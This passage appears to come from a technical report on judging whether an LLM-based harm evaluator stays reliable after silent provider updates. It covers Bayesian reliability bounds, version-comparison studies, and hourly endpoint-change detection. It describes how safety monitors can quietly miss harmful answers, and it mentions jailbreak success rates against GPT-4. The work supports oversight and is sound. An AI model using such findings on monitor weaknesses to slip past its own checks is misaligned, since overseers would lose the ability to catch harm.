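| --- | --- |
| Same as the miss rate (independent checks) | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.2% |
| 90% | 1% |
| 100% | 95% |

In the last row, every check must have the same result as the first, so 3,000 checks provide no more evidence than one. Moderate correlation weakens the evidence much less. The model cannot represent a software update, though, because it keeps p and λ constant.

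Correlation between tests can affect a cautious assessor's confidence even if the assessor doesn't know how strong it is. Salako and Zhao examine an assessor who thinks there is a 5% chance that the tests are positively correlated. In the worst case consistent with this doubt, confidence in the software rises at first as clean tests accumulate, then declines towards zero, because a very long clean run starts to suggest that the tests are too easy or that whoever judges the results is overlooking failures. They also find cases in which a record with some failures justifies more confidence than a perfect one. A few isolated misses would at least show that the company's answers were hard enough to cause the evaluator to make mistakes and that the company's reviewers were paying attention.

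### Credit for the old version

Under the rule used so far, any change, however small, forces the company to discard its 2,400 checks. In *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) consider such a rule arguably "too Draconian". They accept that results from before and after a change are not samples from the same process. But small changes rarely make a system drastically less reliable, so the old results are still relevant, though less so, and it is difficult to say how much less.

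Littlewood and colleagues studied this problem for a system, such as a nuclear plant's protection system, that is replaced with a supposedly better one. They wanted to know what an assessor can conclude about the new system's failure rate from a belief that it is no worse than the old one. Regulators already use similar reasoning. The US Food and Drug Administration has a simplified route for medical devices that are "substantially equivalent" to one on the market, and French railway law requires that changes leave the system at least as safe as before.

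Their method is conservative Bayesian inference. In ordinary Bayesian inference, an assessor assigns a probability to every possible failure rate in advance (the prior) and updates them as results come in. Few people can honestly provide that much detail. In the conservative version, assessors state only the few beliefs they can defend, then use the prior that gives the worst answer while still agreeing with those beliefs. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, stress that this prior is not what the assessor actually believes, and that a different claim about the same system can have a different worst case.

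A simple case needs only arithmetic. The company is 95% sure that the old version met its target, a miss rate of at most 0.1%, and 90% sure that the new version is no worse than the old. In the worst case, the two doubts never coincide:

| | New version no worse | New version worse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old version met the target | 85% | 10% |
| Old version did not | 5% | 0% |

The new version is guaranteed to meet the target only if the old version met it and the new one is no worse. With the least possible overlap between these two conditions, the probability that both hold is 95% + 90% − 100% = 85%. Assuming the least overlap makes little difference here, because treating the conditions as independent would give 85.5%.

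Repeated changes reduce the company's guaranteed belief much more. If the company is 90% sure of each successive update, that belief falls by ten percentage points every time. After ten releases, which involve nine changes, only 5% remains. Credit of this kind may help a company through one update, but not through a year and a half of updates without new checks.

The 85% also doesn't limit how bad the new version could be in the remaining cases. Littlewood and colleagues give a formula for the worst-case expected failure rate, the average over everything the assessor considers possible. With the company's figures, it comes to about 15%, because the evaluator might miss everything in the remaining 15% of cases. Clean checks of the new version quickly rule out such extremes, reducing the worst-case expected miss rate to about 0.16% after 100 checks and about 0.11% after 600. These are averages,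 so they are not directly comparable with the 95% bounds above, but they show that combining old evidence with a modest number of new checks can make the expected miss rate low.

However, no number of clean checks can bring this figure below 0.1%. The company has said only that the old version met the target, so in the worst case the old version barely met it and the new one is no better. Littlewood and colleagues get past this limit by adding a belief that the old system might be perfect. That can be reasonable for a simple reactor shutdown system, but hardly for a language model.

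They also warn against using beliefs about the old version's miss rate as the prior for the new one and then updating them with new checks, even when a company is certain the new version is no worse. The result is too optimistic, because the new version may have improved only where the old one was poor, and only to a middling failure rate, low enough to pass the tests but high enough to matter. In one of their examples, the worst-case expected rate after 100,000 tests without a failure is 26 failures per million demands, whereas reusing the old beliefs gives about 9.

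### How the form of the belief matters

Under some assumptions, more good history for the old version can even reduce confidence in the new one. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022) explain why in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*. Being 90% sure that the new version is no worse leaves a 10% chance that it is worse, and the cases in that 10% might be exactly those in which the old version was excellent. More evidence that the old version was excellent then makes those cases more likely.

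The problem disappears if the 90% applies however good the old version was, an assumption called unconditional improvement. As the old version's clean history grows, confidence that the new one meets its target then approaches 90% before anyone tests it. Only checks of the new version can raise that confidence further. If a good version would miss at most 0.01%, about 830 clean checks would raise the company's confidence in its 0.1% target to 95%, compared with about 3,000 from scratch.

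The best example of unconditional improvement is an independent safety monitor added to an existing system. The combination fails only where the original would have failed, so it should be no worse, whatever the original's failure rate. The company could get close to this by keeping its evaluator, adding a second one, and treating an answer as harmful if either flags it. A provider's update to the weights is different because the retrained model can miss harmful answers that the old one caught.

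Giving partial credit to an earlier track record can also increase the amount of new evidence needed. Salako and colleagues calculate how far an autonomous vehicle must drive without a fatality to support a claim of at most one fatal event per 100 million miles with 95% confidence. Under their assumptions, a vehicle judged without any earlier history needs about 75.5 million miles. If the calculation includes a short history from earlier use and 95% confidence that the new situation is no worse, the vehicle needs more miles in the worst case. A company with few checks of its old evaluator might do better to ignore them and start again.

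### What could justify 90%

In the worst-case sum, every percentage point of doubt about the update costs a point of confidence in the new version, so the company has to defend its 90%. Littlewood and colleagues know of no case in which anyone has put a number on such a belief, and they chose the numbers in their own examples arbitrarily. They and Salako and colleagues do describe evidence that could support one:

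| Evidence that the new version is no worse | Is it available for a hosted evaluator? |
| --- | --- |
| The developer fixed a known fault, and similar fixes have rarely done harm | Only if the provider announces the fix and the company knows how earlier ones turned out |
| The new system is the old one with an added protective layer | Yes, if the company adds the layer itself |
| The developer used better methods | The provider may say so, but better methods can still produce a worse model |
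| Formal analysis of both programs shows fewer failures | No, because the company cannot inspect the model |

All except the company's own added layer depend on information from the provider. After a silent update, the company doesn't know whether the provider fixed a fault, compressed the weights to save money or replaced the model. Littlewood and colleagues suggest 50% as a cautious figure for bug fixes, on the grounds that programmers are more likely to improve a program than to damage it. This would leave the company with a guaranteed belief of 45%. Even 50% seems generous for a change made to cut costs, because the reasoning depends on somebody trying to make the system more reliable.

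The company could instead count how often past updates made its evaluator worse. The formula for clean records applies here too, with updates in place of answers. To be 95% confident that at most 10% of updates do harm, the company would need 29 harmless ones in a row. At one update every two months, that would take almost five years. The company would also have to test the evaluator after each update and assume that the provider's methods had stayed much the same throughout, which they won't have at the present pace of AI development.

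In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion from December 2025, a researcher who worked on the vehicle calculations wrote that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that how confident people can be after a period of safe operation depends heavily on how confident they were before it.

### When an overall improvement hides a loss

Even good evidence that a model has improved may not rule out that it has become worse for the company. The evaluator's overall miss rate is the average of its miss rates for each type of harm, weighted by that type's share of the harmful answers. Those shares may be very different for the provider and the company.

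Suppose there are ten types of harm, and the old version misses 1% of each. The new version misses only 0.5% of nine types but 4% of the tenth, medical misinformation. On a test set with equal shares of each type, the overall miss rate falls from 1% to 0.85%, and the provider can truthfully announce an improvement. But if the company runs a health chatbot, and 60% of its harmful answers are medical misinformation, its miss rate rises from 1% to about 2.6%.

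The company cannot rule this out by tracing what the update changed. Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, conclude that engineers must revalidate the whole system after any retraining. The company could state its belief separately for each type of harm, but then it needs evidence for each. If it divides 600 clean checks equally among ten types, each type gets 60 checks and a bound of about 4.9%.

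An improvement to the chatbot can cause a similar loss. The mathematics of Littlewood and colleagues also covers an unchanged system in a new environment that an assessor thinks is no more demanding. The chatbot is a large part of an evaluator's environment, and a safer chatbot seems less demanding. *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) tested a comparable assumption with a simulated car. A neural network drove the car, and a separate monitor watched for obstacles and braked in an emergency. The researchers saved the network at several stages of training and recorded its crashes, then replayed each run with the monitor on to see how many crashes the monitor would have prevented.

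They found that improving the driver could make the monitor less effective. As the driver learned to avoid the hazards that the monitor handled well, a larger share of the remaining hazards were ones the monitor couldn't handle. Some training even made the driver safer on its own but the car as a whole less safe. The same can happen with a chatbot whose answers are checked by an evaluator. If the chatbot gives 100 harmful answers per million and the evaluator misses 2% of them, 2 get through. If a new version gives only 20, but they are subtle enough that the evaluator misses 30%, 6 get through.

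## Experiments that compare one model version with another

If the company knew how much versions of a model usually differ, it could more easily defend its belief that a new version is no worse. Researchers measure this difference by giving two versions the same inputs and comparing the results. The best-known experiment of this kind tested chatbots on ordinary tasks, but several from 2026 tested evaluators.

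### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT’s Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT at the time. They asked both versions the same questions at a low temperature (0.1) and left the system prompt at its default. The revised paper covers eight tasks:

| Task and measure | Questions | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
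| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Telling prime from composite numbers (accuracy) | 1,000 | 84.0% | 51.1% | 49.6% | 76.2% |
| Counting numbers with a certain digit property (accuracy) | 500 | 83.6% | 35.2% | 30.6% | 48.2% |
| Sensitive questions (share answered) | 100 | 21.0% | 5.0% | 2.0% | 8.0% |
| Opinion survey (share answered) | 1,506 | 97.6% | 23.4% | 94.3% | 96.7% |
| Multi-step questions, with Wikipedia search (exact match) | 7,405 | 1.2% | 37.8% | 22.8% | 14.0% |
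| Writing code (runs and passes tests) | 50 | 52.0% | 10.0% | 22.0% | 2.0% |
| US medical licensing exam (accuracy) | 340 | 86.6% | 82.1% | 54.3% | 54.7% |
| Visual puzzles (exact match) | 467 | 24.6% | 27.2% | 10.9% | 14.3% |

Some results improved and others got worse, and on several tasks the two models changed in opposite directions. GPT-4 got worse at arithmetic but became harder to jailbreak (trick into ignoring its safety training). With a popular jailbreak prompt added, it answered 78% of the sensitive questions in March and 31% in June.

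Average scores can also change little when many individual answers change. GPT-4's accuracy on the medical exam fell by only about four points, but 12.2% of its answers changed. The June version corrected some of the March version's errors and made new ones. Random variation explains little of this kind of change. On the opinion survey, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers differed between the versions, whereas 2.8% differed between two runs of the March version and 7.0% between two runs of the June version.

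### The dispute over prime numbers

The first version of the paper reported a far more dramatic result, that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying primes had dropped from 97.6% to 2.4%. Scientific American repeated this finding in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that all 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. When they tried 500 composite numbers, the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite".

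Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers to their own test. Their breakdown of the answers explains both sets of figures:

| Correct answers from GPT-4 | March | June |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 500 primes | 488 (97.6%) | 12 (2.4%) |
| 500 composites | 352 (70.4%) | 499 (99.8%) |
| All 1,000 | 840 (84.0%) | 511 (51.1%) |

The revised results therefore still include the collapse on primes, but average it with an improvement on composites. A model could nearly match the March version's 70% on composites by checking the last digit, because about two thirds of the composites in the range tested are even or end in 5. Narayanan and Kapoor had left out numbers with small factors to prevent such shortcuts, and concluded that all four versions were equally bad at the task.

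The company's record has a similar weakness. All 3,000 answers in it were harmful, so an evaluator that called everything harmful would also have a perfect record. If an update then made the model tend to call answers harmless, the company could see accuracy collapse as suddenly as it did on primes.

### Capability and behaviour

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capability, what it can do given the right prompt, from its behaviour, what it does in response to a particular prompt. Capability comes mainly from pre-training, the long and expensive first stage of training. Developers then adjust behaviour through regular fine-tuning, which is cheaper. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the paper's findings were all consistent with changed behaviour and did not show that GPT-4 had lost a capability.

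In the coding task, the June version of GPT-4 put formatting marks around its code, and the testing site rejected the result. After Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, the June version's success rate was 70%, compared with 52% for the March version. The newer model wrote better programs but no longer followed the instruction to return only code. It also did not follow the instruction to think step by step in the prime number test, where its average reply shrank from 638 characters to 4.

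The distinction matters a great deal to someone who wants to know whether AI is getting worse, but less to the owner of a tool that has to behave as it did before. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves warn that software built on a model may break when the model's behaviour changes, even if a new prompt could restore the old results.

Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 to give yes-or-no answers in square brackets. By their measure, it complied 99.5% of the time in March and 0.5% in June, because the June version capitalised the first letter. If the company's software searched for "[yes]" and treated any other reply as "no harm found", the evaluator would pass almost every harmful answer after such an update, even though the model still labelled those answers harmful.

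OpenAI offered the March and June versions as separate snapshots, and the researchers chose which one to call. So, despite the paper's title, the experiment compared two known versions and didn't detect a silent update.

### What happens when the judge is upgraded

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, the source of the Mistral result described earlier, also covers upgrades in two other model families. All three pairs of versions have downloadable weights, so the researchers could be sure which version they were running. They registered their main tests in advance and had each judge model score the same machine-learning research proposals.

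| Upgrade | Change in average score | Share of the top 30% that changed | Change beyond that from rescoring with one version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 standard deviations more lenient | 37% | 12 points |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter (could be zero) | 39% | 35 points |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% | 14 points |

The last column shows that the old Mistral version was so inconsistent that much of the 59% would have changed if it had scored the proposals again. Gemma's upgrade changed the ranking the most, even though it changed the average score the least. The new version was much stricter on weak proposals (by 0.80 standard deviations) and more lenient on strong ones (by 0.43), and these changes largely cancelled out in the average.

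The newer versions of Gemma and Qwen also separated sound proposals from flawed ones more clearly. On a small set of 12 sound and 12 flawed proposals, the gap between the two groups' average scores grew from 1.00 to 3.92 standard deviations for Gemma and from 1.88 to 3.17 for Qwen. A company could reasonably want either upgrade, but it would still have to replace its evidence from the old version.

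Mistral 3.2 gave 93% of proposals the same score, but it still wrote a different, specific explanation for each one. Anyone who spot-checked the explanations would probably have thought the judge was working. When asked only to list defects, it also found more in the flawed proposals than in the sound ones. Rewording the prompt restored some of the variation in scores, and the same version did not have this problem when it judged code reviews.

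The researchers also compared two hosted snapshots, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. On 48 test proposals, GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter, and the two disagreed at the score threshold in 12.5% of cases. On a larger set of proposals, GPT-5.5 was 0.73 standard deviations stricter, and the two disagreed in 33% of cases. A small test set can therefore detect a change but badly understate its size.

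Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, compared the scores that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash gave to about 1,500 chatbot responses and 1,500 summaries. The swap was deliberate and between two named models, though Li calls it a "silent version bump". On a scale from 0 to 1, average scores moved by no more than 0.072 on any criterion, but the two models gave exactly the same score only 63% to 84% of the time, depending on the criterion. A dashboard that tracks averages would show very little of this disagreement, some of which may be ordinary variation between calls.

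Some upgrades barely change accuracy. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested four successive releases of the MiniMax model, from M2 to M2.7, against human labels. On the three datasets where the model judged which of two answers was better, accuracy never changed by more than 2.2 points from one release to the next, and none of the nine differences was statistically significant. This is somewhat reassuring for the company, but the medical exam results show that accuracy can stay roughly level while many individual answers change.

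Yang and colleagues also provide an example of a judge that improves on average but not everywhere. They compared the smallest Qwen3 model in their experiment, with 1.7 billion parameters (adjustable weights), with the largest, which has 32 billion:

| Dataset | Examples | Small model | Large model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLMBar, answers written to mislead judges | 419 | 46.3% | 67.8% |
| Chatbot Arena, general human preferences | 1,997 | 62.5% | 68.8% |
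| PandaLM, varied instructions | 894 | 77.9% | 76.9% |
| Judge's Verdict, technical questions | 200 | 59.5% | 53.0% |

The simple average rises by about five points, while agreement with human labels on technical questions falls by 6.5. With only 200 examples, that fall could be due to chance. The comparison is also between two sizes of one model rather than an old release and its successor, and none of the datasets concerns harm. The result makes it plausible that a rising average could hide a loss in one category of harm, but it is not direct evidence of such a loss.

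### What happens when the wording changes

The company can change its evaluator by editing the prompt as much as the provider can by replacing the model. Li kept Gemini 3.1 Pro but told it to score more strictly, saving the top score for flawless work and choosing the lower score when in doubt. The average score for the overall quality of summaries fell by 0.23, whereas changing the model had moved it by 0.048. Only 26% of the scores stayed the same after the prompt change.

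Li meant to make the judge stricter, but rewording a judge's prompt can have large effects even when nobody intends a change. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote 12 prompts that all used the same definition of harm. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used each prompt to judge six models' responses to the 400 requests in HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. The share of DeepSeek V3's responses that it called harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, depending on the prompt. Most of this variation came from surface wording, such as whether the prompt described the judge as a "senior AI safety evaluator" or a "seasoned content safety specialist". For GPT-4.1's responses, the share varied by only 2.1 percentage points.

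The effect also varied greatly by type of harm:

| Category | Requests | Average share judged harmful | Largest difference between prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copyright | 100 | 17.5% | 39.6 points |
| Misinformation | 65 | 7.3% | 5.4 points |
| Chemical or biological | 56 | 5.5% | 4.3 points |
| Cybercrime | 67 | 15.0% | 3.5 points |
| Other illegal activity | 65 | 3.4% | 3.1 points |
| General harm | 22 | 0.8% | 1.6 points |
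| Harassment | 25 | 0.0% | 0.0 points |

Copyright makes up a quarter of the requests and probably accounts for most of the overall range. People disagree about whether a close paraphrase of a protected text is harmful, so the judge's answer unsurprisingly depends on the wording of the prompt. For a company worried about weapons or cybercrime, the relevant figure is closer to four points than 24. The zero for harassment isn't reassuring, because the judge found no harmful responses in that category with any prompt. Zhang had no human labels, so we can't tell from the experiment which prompts missed real harm and which raised false alarms.

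To measure the effect of wording properly, researchers also need to know how often a judge gives different answers to the same prompt. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) gave 25 judges 880 items from human-labelled datasets. Each judge assessed an item twice under each of two wordings of the same instruction. The researchers then calculated how much less often a judge's answers agreed across the two wordings than on identical prompts. On average, rewording lowered agreement by 18.1 points when judges rated the coherence of summaries from one to five, 5.7 points when they decided whether a statement was true, 4.5 points when they chose the better of two responses, and 3.4 points when they chose the more relevant of two passages. Only the first two losses clearly exceeded the two points that the researchers considered meaningful, once they had allowed for similarities between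 models from the same vendor.

The use of five ratings explains more than half of the coherence result. When Bellibatlu and colleagues reduced the ratings to "high" and "low", the loss fell to 7.4 points. A verdict of harmful or harmless is therefore likely to be steadier than a score out of five.

They also found that a model's consistency depended on how it was accessed. Claude Haiku 4.5 repeated its own coherence ratings 99.8% of the time when called directly through the API, but only 68.4% of the time through an agent harness, software that sent the items in batches of 50 and gave no control over temperature. A company that moved its evaluator into such a harness would get much less consistent ratings from the same model and instructions.

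A judge can also keep the same verdict when its instructions do change in meaning. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a test on 1,000 health conversations that reversed only the grading criterion. Every verdict should have flipped, but only 16.8% did for responses written by Gemma and 32.2% for those written by LLaMA. Some of the reversed criteria may have been poor, since a small model, Mistral-7B, wrote them, though the researchers checked them by hand. If the company corrects its definition of "harmful", it can't assume that the evaluator will apply the correction.

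### Benchmarks with a replaced judge

When a benchmark's maintainers replace the judge, they have to rescore old results or start a new series. Vectara, a company that measures how often models invent facts when they summarise documents, started a new series. Its *HHEM 2.1* announced a new leaderboard and an improved version of the judge, a model that detects invented facts. The rankings in Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* now come from that version, and the old rankings, based on HHEM-1.0, are on a separate page. Readers can't directly compare one system's score on the new list with another's on the old list, even though both lists measure the same thing.

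In its August update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI warns that safety test scores from earlier system cards (the safety reports it publishes with its models) are generally not directly comparable with those in the update, because policies, graders and datasets change over time. The update's table includes comparison scores for some earlier models.

Researchers cannot rescore with the old judge once the provider has retired it. TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, originally relied on judges that its developers fine-tuned from OpenAI's Curie model. Those judges are no longer available, and other researchers have trained replacements from an open model.

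*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* tested whether maintainers could instead convert old scores to the new judge's scale after the Qwen and Gemma upgrades. A simple formula could often correct the average for Qwen, but for both families it accounted for less than 8% of the variation in how individual proposals' scores had changed. A formula based only on the old score gives the same result for any two proposals that the old judge scored equally, even if the new judge scores them differently.

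### How far the company can rely on such comparisons

Comparing known versions measures how much they differ on particular inputs, and researchers can repeat the comparison as long as both versions remain available. The company could test its own evaluator this way by sending the 3,000 harmful answers to a new snapshot. Because the old version caught all of them, the test could show that the new version was worse, but not that it was better. If the new version also caught them all, the 0.1% bound would apply to it too, as long as the answers still represent what the chatbot produces.

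Smaller comparisons can't support a claim that strong. Even 400 checks without a miss give an upper bound on the miss rate of about 0.75%. Most published experiments run about that many checks per task, or a few times more, which is enough to detect shifts of several percentage points but not the rare misses that matter most in a safety case.

These experiments also can't show how often live services change, because the researchers chose which versions to compare, usually pairs they expected users to swap. Even if every upgrade changed a third of an evaluator's verdicts, the company would still need to know whether its endpoint changes once a year or once a week, and only repeated tests of that endpoint can provide evidence of this.

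## Continuous monitoring of live model services

A company that uses a hosted model can't inspect its weights, but it can keep sending the same input and compare the replies. The replies vary from one call to the next even when nobody has changed the model, so one unusual reply is weak evidence of an update. The company needs to collect a batch of replies from before a given date and another from after it, then test whether the two differ by more than chance would explain.

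Running benchmarks continuously can be too expensive. DailyBench, an early attempt, ran a benchmark on five hosted models four times a day and ended after 40 days because it cost $5 a day, according to Chauvin and colleagues. Their method, log-probability tracking, costs cents per year.

### How log-probability tracking works

Before a language model writes a token (a word or part of a word), it assigns a probability to every possible token. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities along with the text. A log probability of 0 means certainty, −0.7 means about 50%, and −4.6 means about 1%. If an update lowers a token's probability from 60% to 55%, the log probability immediately drops from −0.51 to −0.60, whereas somebody who sees only the text would need more than a thousand replies from each version to be fairly sure of the difference.

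The log probabilities also fluctuate a little between identical requests, so the method compares averages:

1. Send the prompt "x" and request a single token of output, with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. Providers that support this return between 5 and 20 of them.
2. Repeat until there are N responses from before the date in question and N from after it.
3. Average each token's log probability within each batch. If a token is missing from one response's list, use the lowest value on that list, because the true value cannot be higher.
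4. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, then average these differences over all tokens. The result is the distance statistic, S.
5. Pool all 2N responses, shuffle them into two random batches of N, and calculate S again. Do this many times.

If a<sub>i</sub> and b<sub>i</sub> are the average log probabilities of token i before and after the date, and m different tokens appear, then

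S = (|a<sub>1</sub> − b<sub>1</sub>| + … + |a<sub>m</sub> − b<sub>m</sub>|) / m

The shuffling in step 5 is called a permutation test. If the service did not change, the date of a response doesn't matter, and the shuffled batches should differ about as much as the real ones. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produce an S at least as large as the real one.

Suppose three tokens appear, with averages of −0.50, −1.20 and −3.00 before the date and −0.55, −1.10 and −3.45 after it. The differences are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.45, so S is 0.20. If only 3 of 1,000 shuffles give an S that large, the p-value is 0.003, and the company has good evidence that the service changed.

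Retraining or compressing a model typically alters all its weights, which affects even its replies to inputs that have nothing to do with harmful answers, such as the letter "x". Chauvin and colleagues tried 16 prompts and found that the longest, at 33 tokens, was only about one percentage point more accurate than the shortest.

### Accuracy and cost

To measure accuracy, the researchers made 290 altered versions of five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models by various amounts, deleted some of their weights or added random noise. They then compared log-probability tracking with two rival methods. One was Model Equality Testing, which compares samples of longer replies. The other compared the share of correct answers to 100 multiple-choice algebra questions from MMLU, a standard knowledge test.

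The accuracy score in the table is the probability that a comparison involving a real change has a larger distance than one involving no change. Guessing would score 0.5. The cost is for sending each method's prompts once an hour at GPT-4.1 prices.

| Method | Accuracy (95% interval) | Cost per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 (0.864 to 0.958) | $0.14 |
| MMLU algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802 to 0.944) | $332 |
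| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 (0.612 to 0.731) | $146 |

The first two intervals overlap, so it is uncertain whether log-probability tracking is more accurate than the algebra questions. It clearly costs less, and the three methods also differ greatly in their sensitivity to small changes. Log-probability tracking reliably detected the deletion of one in every 1,024 weights, while the algebra questions required the deletion of about one in 16, and Model Equality Testing required half. Changes made with LoRA, an economical form of fine-tuning that moves the weights much less than regular fine-tuning does, were hard to detect with all three methods.

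The altered models were far smaller than those a company would probably use as evaluators. None of the alterations involved a system prompt or a filter, so the scores don't measure how well the method detects changes at the system layer.

### What hourly checks found

Chauvin and colleagues checked 189 live endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months in 2025, and collected over 1.7 million responses. They could not use a 5% significance level for each test, because 8,760 hourly tests a year would produce about 438 false alarms on an endpoint that never changed.

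They therefore set a much higher threshold. Every hour they calculated S for two adjacent windows of 24 responses. They flagged a change only if S exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. An S of 1.0 means that the typical token became about 2.7 times more or less probable. They would not have flagged the change in the three-token example, which had an S of 0.20.

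Even so, they found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints:

| Provider | Suspected changes | Endpoints | Endpoint-years observed | Changes per endpoint-year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fireworks | 9 | 14 | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| Lambda | 6 | 18 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| Azure | 2 | 4 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Crusoe | 1 | 4 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Nebius | 7 | 36 | 8.2 | 0.9 |
| Chutes | 11 | 71 | 13.0 | 0.8 |
| xAI | 1 | 14 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
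| OpenAI | 0 | 19 | 6.9 | 0.0 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 8 | 1.8 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| All | 37 | 189 | 42.8 | 0.86 |

These are suspected changes because nobody outside the providers knows what happened. The researchers asked some providers about earlier cases in June and July 2025. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. The count may be slightly too high, since two of the changes appeared on both the free and paid endpoints of the same model.

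Of the 37 changes, 34 affected models with open weights. A host can compress these models or replace the software that runs them, even though the published weights stay the same. The other three changes match the totals for xAI and Azure. Those two and OpenAI probably served only closed models, and the other providers only open ones. If so, the rates were about 0.27 changes per endpoint-year for closed models and 1.08 for open ones.

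OpenAI is the main exception to the pattern, with no changes in 6.9 endpoint-years. At the overall rate of 0.86 changes per endpoint per year, the chance of that would have been about 0.3%, so its endpoints were evidently more stable than average, at least in terms of large jumps. Their rate could still be above zero. The 95% upper bound, calculated as for a record without misses, is about 3/6.9, or 0.43 changes per endpoint per year.

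### The chance of an unbroken record

If changes arrive at a constant rate of r per year, the chance that an endpoint goes t years without one is e<sup>−rt</sup>. This gives the company a rough idea of how likely it is that a single version produced its whole record:

| Assumed rate | Changes per year | No change in six months | No change in a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All endpoints | 0.86 | 65% | 42% |
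| Fireworks | 2.2 | 33% | 11% |
| xAI | 0.36 | 84% | 70% |
| OpenAI, at the 95% upper bound | 0.43 | 80% | 65% |

If the company collected its 3,000 verdicts over a year on an average endpoint, it is therefore more likely than not that the endpoint changed at least once during that time.

The average is a poor guide to any particular provider, though. Providers change their models at very different rates, so the average depends on which endpoints the researchers watched. The rates for Nebius and Chutes are close to the average, but these two providers account for half of the observation time and so largely determine it. The rates for small providers are also very uncertain. Azure's two changes in 1.6 endpoint-years are compatible with anything from about one change every five years to four a year.

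Endpoints from the same provider can also differ in how often they change. One model on Nebius and one on Fireworks each had three suspected changes within a few months, while most endpoints had none. A constant rate is a simplification, because a host that replaces its serving software may change many endpoints in the same week. The company would do better to monitor its own endpoint than to rely on any figure in the table.

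### Methods that need only text

Most APIs do not return log probabilities, so several groups have developed tests that use only the text of the replies. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) collects replies to a fixed set of prompts from two sources and measures the similarity of two replies by counting the positions at which they have the same character or token. If replies from the same source resemble each other more than replies from different sources do, the sources probably differ. The test adds the average similarity within each source's replies, subtracts twice the average similarity between the two sources' replies, and uses simulation or shuffling to decide whether the result is larger than chance would produce.

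With about 10 replies to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median power of 77.4%, so it detected a typical real difference about three times in four. The differences included compressed weights and watermarks (hidden statistical patterns in the text). The test nearly always detected when a completely different model replaced the original, though its power fell to about 75% for some pairs within the Llama family. Its low score in the comparison with log-probability tracking reflects how small many of the alterations in that comparison were. Gao and colleagues also found that fine-tuning a model on code detectably changed how it continued Wikipedia articles, which supports the idea that unrelated prompts can reveal a change.

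In the summer of 2024 they tested 31 endpoints that served four of Meta's Llama models, using the published weights as the reference. They concluded that 11 endpoints deviated from the weights, some by as much as a different model would have. Each audit cost less than $1. Percy Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, which was among the nine hosts tested and among those whose endpoints all passed, but according to the paper, no host saw the results before publication.

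A closed model has no published weights to compare with, but the company could still use the test by saving replies from when its reviewers checked the evaluator and comparing them with today's.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a cheaper method that uses "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens are practically tied as the most likely first token of the reply. At temperature 0 a model should always choose the most likely token, so most prompts get the same first token every time. For a border input, tiny variations in the computation determine which of the two tokens the model returns, so the result varies between requests. Even a small change to the weights will usually break the tie, and the model then returns the same token every time. The paper proves that, as the temperature approaches zero, small changes become almost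 impossible to detect with ordinary prompts and very easy to detect with border inputs.

To find border inputs, they send many very short prompts three times each and keep those that produce more than one reply. They then sample each one 50 times as a reference. Later checks use five border inputs with three replies each. Three replies to one prompt wouldn't be enough, because if two tokens are exactly tied, all three replies will agree a quarter of the time even when nothing has changed. The chance of this happening for all five prompts at once is about one in 1,000.

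On altered models like those in the earlier study, hourly checks with border inputs reached an accuracy of 0.9 and cost $2.20 a year. The best competing method that used only text reached 0.61 at the same cost, and reaching 0.88 took $67 a year. The researchers found at least one border input on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints, but they left out expensive endpoints, which probably excluded many of the models that companies use as evaluators.

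One study monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. That is about 2.4 changes per endpoint-year, well above the 0.86 found by tracking log-probabilities. At the higher rate, an endpoint would have only a 30% chance of going six months without a lasting change. The higher figure doesn't replace the lower one, because the two studies used different endpoints and thresholds and 23 days is a short period, but it suggests that 0.86 is not an upper limit.

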